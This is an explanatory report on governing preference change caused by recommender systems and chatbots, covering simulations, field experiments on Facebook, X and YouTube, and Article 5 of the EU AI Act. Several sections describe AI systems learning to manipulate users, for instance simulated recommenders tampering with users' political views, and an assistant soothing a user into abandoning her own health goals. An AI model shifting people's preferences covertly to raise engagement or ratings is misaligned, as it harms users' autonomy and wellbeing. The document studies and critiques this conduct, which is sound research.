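# Governance options for limiting unwanted preference change caused by AI systems

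## How AI systems change what people want, and which changes are unwanted

AI-caused preference change is a change in what a person likes, wants or chooses that happens because software selected what the person saw or talked with them. Most of the research concerns recommender systems, the software that selects and orders content for a user, as in a social media feed or a row of suggested films. Chatbots raise the same concern because companies train many of them on their users' reactions. Preferences also change through friends, books, illness and age, but the policy problem is limited to changes that come from the system and that some of the people affected have grounds to object to. The European Union, China and several American states now have rules relevant to such changes. Judging those rules requires understanding how a system that only counts clicks can change what people want, and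 what would make that change unwanted.

### The loop between feed and user

A recommender can't directly measure what people want, so it relies on behaviour such as clicks, watch time and comments. This measured activity is called engagement, and many platforms set their recommenders to maximise it. Platforms could ask people what they want instead, but *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that industry has largely abandoned systems that use people's own ratings, because they predict behaviour less well.

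The system runs in a cycle. It ranks the available items by predicted engagement and shows the user the top few. The platform logs the user's reactions, uses them to update its model, and ranks again. So the data the system uses to learn a person's tastes is partly a record of its own earlier choices. If a feed never shows cooking videos, the log contains no evidence of whether the user likes them.

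The log also omits people's reasons for clicking. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two students who open accounts on a media platform and click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. Because their logs are identical, the platform would treat both as equally likely to read an article on federal politics, though only the first is interested in the subject. *Recommended Selves* (2026) similarly argues that a system that considers only behaviour cannot tell whether a person watched a video because they prefer videos of that sort or because it caught their eye.

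A large field experiment shows the loop operating on a real platform. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video service that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed, for a randomly chosen group of users. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and their overall use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign week, and the increase persisted for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

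Luo and colleagues explain the result by saying that the campaign revealed preferences users already had. In their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and rarely showed it, so it never collected the clicks that would have corrected the estimate. The campaign forced the content into the feed, users responded, and the system learned from the response. The effect outlasted the boost, which is good evidence that the recommender changed. It is much harder to tell from usage logs whether users' tastes also changed, because click rates rise whether the system uncovers a taste or creates one.

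### Preferences, shifts and preferences about preferences

In this field, a preference is a disposition to want or choose one thing over another. Franklin and colleagues define it more broadly, as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. Their definition deliberately includes habits and emotional reactions, which a definition limited to considered choices would miss.

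A preference shift is a difference between the preferences a person has with an AI system in their life and the preferences they would have had without it. Someone whose tastes stay the same for five years may therefore still have undergone a shift, if those tastes would otherwise have changed.

People also have preferences about their own preferences, usually called meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example of a guilty pleasure, where someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. Conversely, one of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes they liked them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. Some meta-preferences concern how a preference changes. A person may be glad to acquire a taste through study but resent acquiring the same taste through a trick.

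Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. Preference change is any alteration of preferences, whatever its cause. Permissible change respects what people want their preferences to be and how they are willing to have them altered; the standard examples are learning and deliberate work on one's own character. Manipulation bypasses a person's capacity for reflective choice, as subliminal techniques and induced addiction do. Franklin and colleagues leave the exact border between permissible change and manipulation open. To draw it, they call for a joint effort by psychology, computer science, economics, philosophy, law and other fields, which they name "Preference Science". They want experiments that measure preference itself as the outcome, whereas most existing work measures behaviour.

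One argument for urgency is that preferences shape behaviour, but behaviour also shapes preferences. People often do something first and come to like it afterwards. Designers who steer behaviour often defend this by saying that they leave people's goals alone and only make some options easier. If repeated behaviour produces new preferences, that defence fails, because changing what people do today also changes what they will want later.

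### A ten-round example

A hypothetical example shows how a system can get more clicks by shifting a user's preferences. In each of ten rounds, the system shows the user either item A or item B. The probability that the user clicks on A when shown it stays at 0.30. The probability for B starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.05 each time the system shows B.

One version of the system maximises the chance of the next click. In the first round it shows A, because the user's chance of clicking is 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B. The chance for B rises only when B is shown, so the system shows A in all ten rounds. The expected total is 3.0 clicks, and the user's preferences don't change.

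A second version plans over all ten rounds. If it shows B every time, expected clicks per round rise in steps of 0.05, from 0.20 in the first round to 0.65 in the tenth, and the total after *n* rounds is 0.20*n* + 0.05*n*(*n* − 1)/2. This strategy loses clicks at the start and recovers them later.

| Round | Probability of a click on B, after B in every earlier round | Expected clicks so far, always A | Expected clicks so far, always B |
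|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 3.00 | 4.25 |

The planning system therefore always shows B, for an expected total of 4.25 clicks. By the end, the user's probability of clicking on B has risen from 0.20 to 0.70. Nobody intended that change, but the engineers asked for clicks over ten rounds, and raising the probability was the best way to get them.

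Short-sightedness gives less protection than the example suggests. If a temporary promotion shows the user B three times, the probability for B rises to 0.35. Because that is higher than 0.30, the next-click system will show B from then on, raising the probability further each time.

The arithmetic also has nothing in it about whether the change is bad. B could be cello lessons or clips of people gambling.

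### What researchers have found in simulations

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued informally in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a system rewarded for predicting users does better if it makes them more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) made this argument testable. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score either by improving its predictions or by changing users until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present when a behaviour would raise the score, and hidden when the learning system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Many recommenders are harmless in this respect only because their training keeps the incentive hidden.

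Krueger and colleagues ran experiments to find out what might reveal it. In one, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gained half a point immediately and lost a full point in the next round. A program built to maximise only its present reward should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With this method, the programs often cooperated, sacrificing present reward to shape their own future circumstances. The reward had not changed, but the selection step favoured learners whose situation had improved.

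Population-based training had a similar effect in a toy news recommender, where seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic and a poor match drove users away. It produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also moved users' interests faster and further. Only systems above about 60 per cent accuracy showed the extra shift. Krueger and colleagues simulated the users and programmed them to be influenced, so the experiment is not evidence of how suggestible people are. It does show that auditors who review only a system's stated objective can miss the problem, because a change in training procedure can expose an incentive that the objective already contained. One proposed remedy rotated the learners among separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

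Kasirzadeh and Evans introduced the term "user tampering" for when a recommender system manipulates a user's opinions through its suggestions to raise long-term engagement. Their simulated system made 30 consecutive recommendations to one of five artificial users, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, clicked on left-wing items with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Drawing on research about polarisation, they assumed that content from the opposing side makes people more partisan.

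The trained system learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing reactions to left-wing and centrist items. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing items, which the user seldom clicked on but which pushed the user further left. In the remaining half, it showed left-wing items, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not try to shift the centrist user, because tampering gained nothing there. The strategy carried over to artificial users that were not part of the training.

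Tampering earned the system little extra reward in this setting. A crude policy that recommended at random for ten rounds, then stuck with whichever source had done best, did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this troubling because training repeatedly converged on tampering even though this safer policy was available. But it also means that a firm might sometimes avoid tampering without losing much. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that a model with three sources and five users gives little guidance about how the behaviour would appear on a real platform.

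A later simulation, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), compared a system that planned for long-term engagement with one that optimized only for the next choice. The planning system scored 7.49, against 5.71 for the other. It also drove users into a narrow region of possible tastes where their choices were easier to predict. The next-choice system did the same, but more weakly. Here too, the simulation contained such a region by design.

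Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proved a more general result for a simple class of cases in which influence can irreversibly move a person from one set of preferences to another. If the average reward a system can earn after the change exceeds the best it can earn without it, then any system that maximises the user's moment-to-moment ratings over a long enough period will cause the change. In their example, Bob rates a feed of conspiracy theories at −100 until the feed converts him, and at +100 afterwards. From the third step on, converting him earns the system more total reward than not converting him. They add that shortening the period does not solve the problem. Clickbait earns reward immediately but reduces trust later, so a short-sighted system will serve clickbait that a far-sighted one would stop serving.

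In all of this research the preference shift is a side effect, but in work on proactive recommendation it is the goal. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) describes such recommendation as "actively guiding user preference in a desired direction". *ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example, in which a streaming service has just bought an exclusive jazz catalogue and needs to attract listeners who do not yet care for jazz. The *ProRL* system picks a chain of intermediate items, each acceptable in itself, that leads the user to a target chosen by the platform. A science-fiction fan might go from *WALL-E* to *Zootopia* to *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*, and arrive at comedy. Part of the training reward is the change, from before the chain to after it, in the log-probability that the user accepts the target, so the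 system is trained directly to shift preferences.

Hou and colleagues tested the guiding method on user models fitted to real viewing and purchase data, with no live users. Guiding people towards unfamiliar things can serve them well, for example by widening a narrow feed. But *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* observes that most earlier work does not clearly specify how the targets are chosen, and users might reasonably want to know that before they are guided.

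The simulated users are becoming more elaborate. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with language models that have profiles and memories, which develop as recommendations arrive. This allows richer experiments, but a language model may not react to a feed as a person would.

### Four tests of "unwanted"

None of this settles which shifts are objectionable. The literature offers four main tests, and each runs into trouble somewhere.

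The first test is whether the change fits the person's meta-preferences, their preferences about what they want. Ashton and Franklin argue that only meta-preferences can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, because the same feed can cause both. A running video might make a viewer want to train, for example, which is welcome if the viewer had hoped for that change. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people about an item's likely effect before showing it, as film classifications do, or tell users which tastes it has inferred and let them reject the wrong ones.

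A system may also change the meta-preferences. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximise her later satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She would have objected to this outcome beforehand but approves of it afterwards, and the test does not specify which judgement to use.

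A second approach compares the person with how they would have turned out without the system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses this comparison to limit how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from a reference path. The choice of path depends on culture and stage of development. This test does not rely on what the person says after the system has influenced them.

But nobody can observe what a user would have wanted without the system. The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues instead used the preferences a user would develop while looking at a random feed. They call the result an approximation, and it is a rough one, because a random feed can also influence preferences and hardly anyone would otherwise be looking at a stream of random items. The choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. In the ten-round example, the system accounts for a shift of 0.50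 towards B if the user would otherwise have stayed at 0.20, but only 0.10 if friends would have brought the user to 0.60 anyway.

The third test is whether the influence bypassed the person's reflection, an idea behind most legal and philosophical accounts of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) surveys these accounts and treats covertness as one dimension of manipulation, alongside incentives, intent and harm. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. People can neither consent to nor resist an influence they do not notice. Scholars disagree on whether manipulation must be covert, and Ashton and Franklin hold that a person can see exactly how a manipulation works and still fall for it.

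The test for covert influence doesn't distinguish well between feeds. Hardly any users understand how a recommender picks its items, and Carroll and colleagues point out that many AI systems, including helpful ones, may count as covert for that reason alone. Asking users whether they noticed an influence is also unreliable, because they may be mistaken about how the system works and the question tends to prompt a yes.

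The last test is whether the influence harmed the person. Courts and regulators know this test best, and Carroll and colleagues cite a definition in which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. The test allows influences that many people accept, such as making organ donation the default on a form. However, harm can be hard to attribute. Carroll and colleagues note that no recommender can make a user addicted in a single step, so an investigator looking for one harmful act may find several thousand acts that are each harmless. The investigator must then show how the person would have fared without the whole series, which can't be observed, as in the second test.

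The tests can also give conflicting results. If item B in the ten-round example is a series of running videos, and the user has long wanted to enjoy running, the shift satisfies the user's meta-preferences and does no harm. But it also takes the user's preferences far from what they would have been without the system, and the user did not know it was happening. A rule based on the first or fourth test would permit the shift, while a strict rule based on the second or third would not.

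Combining the tests does not obviously help. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight formal answers to which of a person's preferences a system should serve, including their initial, current and final preferences and those they would have developed without the system's influence. Each answer either rewards influence that seems clearly bad or is so cautious that it may leave the system with nothing to do. The strictest permits only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction by the system, and in Bob's case only inaction passes. They conclude that a definitive standard may not exist, but are somewhat reassured that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

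### Why a firm that earns from engagement rarely applies them

A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so it tracks engagement, which doesn't measure preference change. Carroll and colleagues wrote in a 2022 paper that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as "performing well" while the user remained engaged. In the ten-round example, the firm gains 1.25 expected clicks by changing the user's preferences, but it doesn't record what the user would have thought of the change.

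Each test, by contrast, burdens the firm. To learn meta-preferences, it must interrupt people with questions and then act on answers that predict clicks less well than past clicks do. To compare users with a life without the system, it must withhold the ordinary feed from some of them, and it gives up revenue if it acts on the comparison. When Carroll and colleagues trained their planning recommender with a penalty for moving users away from their initial tastes and from the random-feed baseline, its engagement score fell about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. To test for bypassed reflection, the firm would have to explain its ranking in terms ordinary users can follow. A study of harm may produce evidence for a lawsuit. Outside researchers cannot easily run these tests themselves, because they need the owner's permission to monitor a deployed system, and Carroll and colleagues observe that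 owners rarely give it when the findings could damage their reputation.

Commercial interest corrects some preference shifts. According to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored recommenders with longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, because viewers who lose trust in their recommendations eventually watch less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) describes users who also resist, sometimes ignoring recommendations on purpose to keep their tastes from drifting. Both forces depend on someone noticing a loss. If a user clicks more than before, stays longer and no longer minds the change, the firm has no commercial reason to look further.

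## What experiments on real feeds have found

A randomised experiment can estimate what a group of users would have wanted without a recommender, although nobody can observe this for a single user. Researchers assign users to different feeds at random and compare the groups afterwards. Because only chance decided who got which feed, a difference too large for chance to explain comes from the feed. Some researchers have run these experiments with the platform's cooperation. Others have worked without its permission, by paying users to change a setting the app already offers or by asking them to install a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear.

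Most of these experiments measure political attitudes, often affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters and the other party's. Surveys measure warmth on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Researchers report many other effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile.

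### Removing the algorithm from Facebook and Instagram

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta on two platforms it owns, Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. The researchers replaced the usual ranked feed with a chronological one for users chosen at random from a large consenting group. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, the researchers detected no effect on polarization or the other main political attitudes they measured.

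Companion experiments on the same platforms reduced posts from like-minded sources, removed reshared posts or removed political advertising. These also left polarization unchanged. Together, the experiments are the best evidence that feed algorithms matter little for politics. But the participants had been using ranked feeds before the study. Three months without the algorithm did not change their attitudes in the chronological-feed experiment, which leaves open whether the algorithm had changed them earlier.

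### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological "Following" feed and a "For you" feed, which its algorithm ranked and filled partly with posts from accounts they didn't follow. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 3,759 (76 per cent) had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 1,206 (24 per cent) the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers could compare people assigned to switch feeds with those assigned to stay on the same one.

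Switching on the algorithmic feed moved opinions on current issues in a conservative direction. People who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (95 per cent confidence interval 0.8 to 10.2). They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (1.8 to 13.0). On an index combining all the questions on policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). Party identification and affective polarization did not change. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from the University of St.Gallen, one of the researchers' universities, suggests that opinions on current issues are more malleable than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

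Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. If its influence lasted only while people used it, those who left should have become more liberal by about as much as newcomers became more conservative. Instead, the estimated effect on the same index was 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction. The p-value Gauthier and colleagues report implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which is consistent with a slight reversal but not with one of 0.12.

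The experiment didn't directly test whether switching the algorithm off undoes the effects of switching it on, because no participant switched it on and then off, and the two results come from different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain both the choice of feed and the reaction to it.

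The accounts people followed give a more specific reason to think the effects persist. Among the 2,387 participants whose follow lists the researchers could examine, those newly exposed to the algorithm became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow at least one conservative account (0.5 to 7.0). The increase was clearest for conservative political activists, at 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32), while follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly. People who had the algorithm switched off kept following much the same accounts.

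A chronological feed is built from the accounts a person follows. Some participants let an extension record what both feeds would have shown them. After people had used the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their *chronological* feeds was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than for people who had never left the chronological feed, an increase of about 60 per cent. Anyone who switched back would therefore have returned to a feed shaped in part by their time with the algorithm.

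An off switch is therefore most effective for people who use it before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow. If they use it later, it stops new recommendations but leaves the old follows in place, and they have to remove these one by one to get their earlier feed back. This mechanism may also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram. It is consistent with experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, and so lost their followed accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite two of these. Leaving Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment and lowered self-reported net votes for Trump in a 2020 experiment, though the second effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

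The direction of the shift is specific to X in 2023. Posts by conservatives were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, posts by political activists were 27 per cent more common, and posts by news organisations were 58 per cent less common. Nearly all the change in opinion was among Republicans and independents. Another owner could promote different content, and X could have changed its ranking during the study or since then without telling anyone.

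### Reranking hostile posts

Switching a whole feed on or off changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved only hostile political posts in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, an experiment run without X's cooperation during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which scored political posts on eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

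After three days of ordinary use, the researchers changed the feeds for seven days. In one experiment with 727 people, they moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91 per cent. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, they added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. An earlier version of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the effects on the 100-point thermometer. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters than their control group (0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17).

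Both intervals come close to zero, but the two effects are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Short surveys inside the feed found similar changes in warmth, and changes of about four or five points out of 100 in anger and sadness. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey, and the researchers did not track the change in warmth beyond the day after the experiment. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from the most heated phase of an election and from users whose feeds were already full of politics.

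This experiment shows that attitudes respond to ranking, but it doesn't show that X's algorithm makes people more hostile, since the comparison was with a feed the researchers had altered. A year earlier, Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithm with a chronological feed and found no difference in affective polarization.

The largest test of reranking across platforms ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. One alternative raised compassionate or well-reasoned posts and lowered insulting ones, and another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum.

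Pooling all five, the researchers found that affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). This included a 1.5-point narrowing of the gap on the thermometer, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. The two alternatives just described had the clearest individual effects, with reductions of 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence did not change detectably, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the last survey. Dropout did not differ between the groups, so it probably didn't create the effect, but those who stayed may differ from those who left.

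Reranking can change behavior as well as attitudes. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, hid toxic posts from users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and what they wrote became less toxic. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, detected no loss of engagement, and in the experiment by Stray and colleagues active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 on X. The commercial cost of such changes evidently depends on the platform and on what replaces the missing posts.

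### YouTube and TikTok

The evidence is thinner for video. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The researchers manipulated recommendations to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics describe, in which each video leads to more of the same or to something more extreme. This had little effect on participants' political views. However, participants used a site that the researchers had built to resemble YouTube, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* puts average viewing at 23 minutes. The result is evidence against the idea that one session can substantially change people's political views, but we can infer little from it about the effects of watching for several years.

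*What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026) reports a field experiment with young adults at a large American public university. Watching political influencers increased negative emotion but did not seem to change political attitudes. The experiment tested a kind of content rather than TikTok's ranking. Other researchers audit the ranking with automated accounts, as *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes, but these audits can't measure changes in people's attitudes. A Taiwanese team has registered a study, *Identifying Political Manipulation Behind TikTok's Algorithm*, on whether the app suppresses politically sensitive content, which is due to finish at the end of December 2026.

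| Experiment | Platform and users | Length of treatment | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | Algorithm off | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 1,206 | 7 weeks | Algorithm on | 0.12 SD more conservative on current issues (0.04 to 0.21) |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 3,759 | 7 weeks | Algorithm off | 0.02 SD more conservative (about −0.03 to 0.06) |
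| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 727 | 7 days | Fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer to other party (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 529 | 7 days | More hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, 9,386 | Three to five months | Five alternative rankings | 0.027 SD less polarized (p < 0.05) |
| Liu and colleagues | Imitation of YouTube, nearly 9,000 | About 23 minutes | More one-sided recommendations | Little or none |

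*SD = standard deviations.*

### What these designs cannot detect

None of these experiments lasted more than about six months, whereas people use the same platforms for years. Effects can level off, so a decade's effect can't be estimated by scaling up the effect of seven weeks. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effects they measured had already leveled off, since users generally adjust to a ranking change within about three months. But nobody has kept a group of new users away from the algorithm for years and compared them with everyone else.

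A bigger gap is that these experiments miss changes that reach everyone at once, because they measure only the difference between two groups. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking causes such changes by giving some messages a wider audience. People who post learn what spreads, and they gradually change what there is for anyone to read. If politicians write angrier posts because anger spreads, users with chronological feeds see angrier posts too, so comparing the two groups shows no difference. The fall in toxic writing that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues observed supports one step in this argument, that what people see affects what they post.

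The experiments also did not measure tastes, which can change without any change in political opinion. A person can come to want more gambling clips, for example, or lose interest in long films. The closest measure was which accounts people chose to follow on X. Engagement is a poor measure of tastes. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports on research which found that X's feed favours posts at odds with users' stated values, perhaps because users reply to argue with them. A system that counts those replies as interest will show users more posts they dislike.

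The researchers also did not ask participants whether they welcomed the change in themselves, so the results measure preference shifts without showing which were unwanted. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 per cent of participants said that the extension had not affected their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. This suggests that participants were unaware of the effect, and the group that became warmer towards its opponents was as unaware as the group that became colder. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions even when the aim is to reduce hostility.

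Averages can hide people who are badly affected. An average shift of 0.03 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by 0.03, or that three people in a hundred moved by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all. Among the 1,206 people in the switch-on comparison on X, a vulnerable 3 per cent would be about 36 people, far too few to study separately. Opposite movements can also cancel out. The tampering strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation pushed left-wing users left and right-wing users right, which would average out to no change on a left–right scale. The samples also leave out many of the people regulators worry about most. The participants were adults, the average age in the X study was about 50, and the extensions worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones.

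### Are the effects too small to regulate?

Sceptics can make a strong case from these results. The experiments run with Meta's cooperation changed feeds drastically during a bitter election, and attitudes did not change. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, concluded from this in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Andy Guess, that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarization. The effects researchers have found are small, such as a degree or two on a 100-point thermometer or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and several of the intervals come close to zero. Stray and colleagues tested ten primary outcomes, and only three changed. Even on X, where opinion shifted most clearly, party loyalties did not change.

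The alternatives have drawbacks too. The chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram showed people more untrustworthy content, and the friendlier rankings left users slightly less satisfied. A legislator who mandates a different feed would certainly make it worse in some way for hundreds of millions of people, to prevent a harm that researchers can barely detect.

Part of this case is weaker than it looks. The Meta experiments measured what happens when the algorithm is taken away from people who have long used it, and the experiment on X suggests that this understates the algorithm's original effect on them. Whether an effect is small also depends on the comparison. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so the 1.5-point reduction that Stray and colleagues achieved equals about two and a half years of that rise. A ranking change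 also reaches every user of a platform and can run indefinitely, unlike a workshop or an advertising campaign. Changing the minds of 5 or 6 in every 100 users about a live political question can matter in a close contest, though X's users are only some of the voters and the experiment on X found no change in partisanship.

The rest of the reply depends on effects that nobody has measured, such as those on the supply of posts, on children or on people who use a feed for ten years. These effects could be large or negligible, and a gap in the evidence isn't evidence of harm. A platform can, at little expense, keep a random group of new users as a control for years, or change the ranking for an entire region and see how people there begin to post, while outside researchers have to recruit volunteers a few thousand at a time. So the existing results are a stronger argument for requiring platforms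 to run and disclose such tests than for mandating any particular feed. They also suggest that a prohibition will seldom apply to ordinary feeds if a regulator must first prove a large change in identifiable people.

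## Banning manipulative AI: Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a general law on artificial intelligence that sets stricter rules for riskier systems and, in Article 5, bans some practices outright. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned AI systems that harm people by manipulating or deceiving them, and Article 5(1)(b) has banned systems that harm people by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both provisions concern distorted behaviour, and neither mentions preferences. A system that changes what people want therefore breaks these rules only if the change leads, or is reasonably likely to lead, to behaviour that causes significant harm.

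The Act doesn't define most of the key terms. The fullest official interpretation is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but regulators will probably start from them. The Commission says the bans should be read narrowly because violating them interferes most with other people's freedom and carries the Act's highest fines.

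### What a regulator must show under Article 5(1)(a)

The ban applies to companies that place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. A regulator must establish all of the following, with a plausible causal link between them:

- The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique has the objective or the effect of "materially distorting" the behaviour of a person or group.
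- It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A subliminal technique works without the person's awareness. The usual example is an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. The European Commission also includes influence when people don't know how it works or how it affects the way they form values and opinions. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) had recommended almost the same definition in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. Read literally, this definition would cover nearly every recommender, and the test for covert influence has the same weakness. The Commission's examples, such as masked sounds and hidden pictures, are much narrower. The closest to a feed is a system that alters people's sense of time,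 making them impatient and dependent.

Purposefully manipulative techniques are those that aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases. The European Commission counts a technique as purposefully manipulative even if no human intended it to manipulate. A system may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation earned it a higher reward. Tampering arose in the second way in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, without anyone asking for it. However, the Commission excuses manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider took appropriate precautions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist.

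Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, for example when a chatbot uses a synthetic voice to pose as someone's friend. A chatbot that simply gets facts wrong will usually fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

The regulator can rely on either the technique's objective or its effect. The objective may belong to the company or to the system itself, and the effect need not have happened yet. The European Commission borrows this approach to effects from EU consumer law, under which an authority asks how a practice is likely to affect an average consumer and need not prove that it changed anyone's behaviour. If an AI system targets a group, the authority would consider an average member of that group, but it may consider particular individuals if the manipulation is highly personalised.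 This is easier than proving a large change in identifiable people, but the likely distortion must still be substantial.

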